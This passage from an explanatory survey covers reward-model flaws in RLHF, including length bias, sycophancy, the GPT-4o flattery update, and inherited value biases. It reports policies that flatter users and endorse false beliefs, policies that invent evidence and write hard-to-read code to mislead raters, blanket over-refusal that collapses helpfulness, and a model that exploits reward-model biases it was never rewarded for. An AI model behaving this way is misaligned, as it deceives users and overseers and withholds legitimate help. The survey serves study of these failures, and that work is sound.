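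Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, got a different result when they trained longer. They rewarded a Llama 2 policy for the number of words in its replies and measured quality with a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Kim and Seo point out that the earlier study trained for at most 400 steps, so it may have covered only the period of improvement. The earlier study also used a different length reward, which fell when a reply exceeded its target length, whereas Kim and Seo's had no upper limit.

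Kim and Seo then built a better reward by hand. Penalising repeated phrases made the decline much smaller, and adding a reward for relevance to the question largely removed it. The gold score rose most steadily when they rewarded length only for open-ended questions and rewarded similarity to a reference answer for the rest. Rewarding relevance alone did not work. Length seems to contribute to the gold score, but only in combination with other qualities. The gold model was trained on AI feedback, so it may reward length more than people would.

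### Who prefers the longer reply?

The raters only slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the human choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when Singhal and colleagues scored eight replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The correlation was highest on WebGPT, where length was the weakest predictor of the raters' choices.

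Their analysis of training suggests why. The reward models learned little from most comparisons and continued to score the two answers almost equally. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model that can't identify the more accurate answer may rely on length far more than the raters did.

If an imbalance in the data were the whole cause, removing it should solve the problem. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often:

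| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Correlation with length before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On Stack, the policy trained with the new reward model wrote replies of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the new reward model could barely predict choices. On RLCD, it still favoured long replies even though the length imbalance was gone.

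In a later experiment, reported in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues used the same comparisons to train two kinds of reward model. GPT-4 had chosen the better of each pair of dialogue summaries, and it chose the longer one 61% of the time. They trained one policy with an ordinary reward model. For the other, they trained a model to rewrite rejected summaries as preferred ones, then rewarded the policy for each token that agreed with the rewrite and penalised it for each token that didn't.

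With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the ordinary reward model increased the average length from 147 to 164, and GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the originals 54% of the time. With the rewriting model, the average length was 145 and GPT-4 preferred the new summaries 81% of the time. Both reward models were trained on the same choices, so training on those choices does not necessarily lead to longer summaries. But rewarding agreement with a rewritten summary also discourages the policy from adding to it, so the method may have limited length without judging quality better.

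### Sycophancy

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of task and traced part of it to human feedback. Raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

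Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a prompt that contains such a belief, they divide the starting policy's replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. The optimal policy agrees more often than the starting policy if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the replies that agree.

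When the KL penalty is strong, this is nearly the same as comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.15 for agreement.

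| β | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| *Starting policy* | 50% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 74% |

Developers who tested the policy at a β of 1 would find that training reduces sycophancy, but this would not hold for a policy trained with half the penalty. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. If it almost always corrects a particular mistake, training has few agreeing replies to reinforce, so moderate training has little effect.

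Shapira and colleagues also work out which bias in raters would produce a reward model that favours agreement. They assume unlimited comparisons and a perfect Bradley-Terry fit, so any error comes from the raters. Agreeing replies then get a higher average reward than correcting replies if the raters' log-odds of choosing agreement, averaged across all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, are above zero. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If raters choose agreement 57% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 52% of comparisons, but correcting replies get the higher average reward because the strong rejection of agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for it in the other nine.

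One experiment used factual questions to which the researchers had added a user's wrong answer or an unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling chose sycophantic replies more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, where the reward models favoured correction.

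The reward models therefore scored sycophantic answers lower on most of these questions, and an average over all prompts could hide the exceptions. A PPO-trained policy was more sycophantic overall than the supervised version, but this compares only one pair of models. The experiment didn't test raters, so it can't show whether the reward models had learned the raters' bias or mispredicted their preferences.

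Shapira and colleagues suspect that the person who writes a prompt is a poor judge of the replies. Someone who holds a false belief may reveal it in the question and then reject a reply that corrects it. If so, having a different person judge the replies should produce a less sycophantic policy. They did not test this conjecture.

Wang and colleagues describe a test of twelve models in which the larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed. So a more capable policy could become more sycophantic even if the reward model's bias stayed the same.

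### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the adjustments had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might sometimes have made the problem worse.

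OpenAI released the update after the model did well on automated evaluations and users in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. If users really did prefer the flattering replies, a reward model that predicted their ratings more accurately would have made the update worse. OpenAI's explanation is informed, but the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the adjustments and measured how much the ratings contributed.

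### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Raters also make mistakes because checking an answer takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a policy would learn to exploit these mistakes without anyone intending it to. They trained policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

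People were more likely to accept the policies' answers after training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The policies had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run.

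Here the raters' judgement gets worse as the policy changes. New comparisons would not correct this, because raters would again approve of the persuasive wrong answers and the reward model would learn to score them highly. Raters with a longer time limit would presumably catch more errors, but commercial raters also work under time pressure, and some answers would take even an expert hours to verify.

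The experiment also shows why rising approval is weak evidence of progress. People may prefer a new policy's answers because they are better or only because they are more convincing. The researchers could tell the difference on these tasks because they knew the correct answers.

### Apologies and refusals

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The policy learned to earn reward by apologising, and kept apologising until the training run collapsed. The paper offers the case as an illustration, without measurements, and doesn't establish whether raters liked the apologies themselves or liked replies containing them for other reasons. Showing both the reward model and raters pairs of replies that differ only in an added apology would separate the two explanations.

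The same paper reports that the policy's hidden states differ between replies that exploit a reward model and normal replies. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers hand-picked eight exploitative and eight normal replies and compared their hidden states. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploitative replies, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. This difference might help developers detect a known exploit. However, replies full of apologies also differ from normal ones in their wording, so a difference in hidden states is unsurprising and may not reveal exploits that are harder to see.

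Refusing to answer is a more costly habit. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on comparisons about safety and measured helpfulness with a separate reward model. These are the results for their 7-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4 judging safety against the starting version:

| Policy | Average helpfulness score | Standard deviation | Win rate for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.65 | 3.49 | 50% |
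| PPO with an ordinary reward model | −12.23 | 1.25 | 60% |
| PPO with the rewriting model | −4.03 | 2.74 | 81% |

The ordinary reward model pushed the policy towards stock refusals. Helpfulness collapsed, and safety improved less than it did for the policy trained with the rewriting model, which kept most of its helpfulness. Blanket refusals were therefore not necessary for safety on these prompts. The ordinary reward model had learned that refusals were safe, but not that a helpful and safe reply was better, a problem also seen with Anthropic's policies that recommended therapy at the first sign of displeasure.

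### Less varied replies

The standard deviation in the table also fell, from 3.49 to 1.25. Zhou and colleagues treat this as an indirect sign that the replies had become less varied, since near-identical refusals get near-identical scores. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues had measured variety directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) and found that RLHF produced much less varied output than supervised training, although it helped models cope with unfamiliar prompts.

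Reward model errors can make a model's outputs less varied even when they favour no particular style. Suppose the starting policy writes two story openings equally often and raters like them equally, but the reward model scores one 0.1 points higher. With a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy will write that opening almost every time, whereas a perfect reward model would have left the two equally likely.

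*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) presents evidence that human raters favour familiar, typical text when they compare replies. A reward model that learns this preference accurately will steer the policy towards the most conventional of several good answers.

The training algorithm is a third possible cause of the loss of variety. Wang and colleagues describe research on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcing successful samples made everything the policy had not sampled less likely, including reasonable alternatives. Penalising failures preserved more variety. Some variety could therefore be lost even with a flawless reward.

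Gans shows how a narrower policy can fail users whose priorities differ from those in the reward. In a simplified version of the argument, a detailed reply scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for brevity, and a short one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward gives completeness a weight of 70%, the detailed reply scores 0.72 overall and the short one 0.62, so a policy trained hard enough will always give the detailed reply. A user who gives brevity the 70% weight would score the detailed reply 0.48 and the short one 0.78.

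Gans compares the trained policy with an ideal system that keeps all the possible replies and selects one after learning what the user wants. The result also concerns a fixed prompt. A user who asks for a short answer changes the prompt, and a well-trained policy can respond to that. The loss mainly affects people who don't state their preferences or who want to choose from several different suggestions.

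### Values from the reward model's base model

A reward model may keep some preferences of the language model it started from, even after it is fitted to comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested ten open reward models using lists of words that psychologists associate with different values. Those built on Llama models tended to favour words about agency (achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma models favoured words about communion (affection and belonging).

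The developers of public reward models use different data, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same procedure, changing only the base model. The difference remained, and it was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of preference data. They also found a corresponding difference in the probabilities that the base models assigned to the words.

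These values come from the base model rather than from the raters or the developers' instructions. When comparisons don't settle how to rank two replies, the base model's existing tendencies help determine the ranking. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained model overrated the same replies. Developers may choose a base model for its cost or accuracy, but the scores for individual words show that this is partly a choice about values. The scores don't show how much a policy's advice would change.

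### Effects that researchers have only predicted

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's temporary state could also affect a policy. People who judge distressing material for long periods, with little support, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A policy trained on their choices might reassure distressed users for too long before suggesting practical help.

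The 3-point shift in the earlier example could arise if 20% of comparisons came from raters in such a state and the state shifted their preferences by 15 percentage points. These figures are illustrative. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little direct evidence about people who compare a model's replies, and they make no claim about how any existing model acquired its behaviour.

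Hiring more raters would not remove such a shift if they all worked under similar conditions. The shift might also be hard to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, their judgements estimate the average preference about as precisely as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate of the bias less certain, though it doesn't make the bias larger.

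If the hypothesis is right, raters should favour validating replies more as their exposure to distressing material increases, though only companies with records of individual raters can check this. Stable rater preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Outsiders can test whether a model's extra warmth appears mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness, and whether it delays practical advice there. Equal warmth on every topic would suggest general training for a friendly tone. The predicted pattern would not prove the cause, because a company might have designed its model to behave that way.

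### A policy that learns to exploit reward models in general

In the cases so far, a policy finds a weakness through trial and error. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested what happens when a model has been trained on descriptions of such weaknesses in advance. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described many supposed reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit only some of these biases.

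The model also began to exploit the biases left out of this second stage, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had only seen text stating that reward models give those behaviours high scores. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

If a policy learns each bad habit separately, correcting the reward model's score for a habit removes the incentive for it. A policy with a general tendency to follow reward model biases could switch to any other bias described in its training data, including one that the current reward model doesn't have. Its behaviour would then depend on what it had learned about reward models as well as on the scores it received, so developers would also need to look for habits that the current reward model doesn't favour.

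The researchers also asked four teams to investigate the model without saying what they had done to it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they discovered its objective using methods that included searching the data and examining the model's internal features. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover the objective.

The researchers deliberately created this tendency, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF produces it, or how often. But similar conditions could occur in ordinary training. The text that language models learn from is likely to include published research on reward model biases, and ordinary training rewards a policy whenever it exploits one of them.
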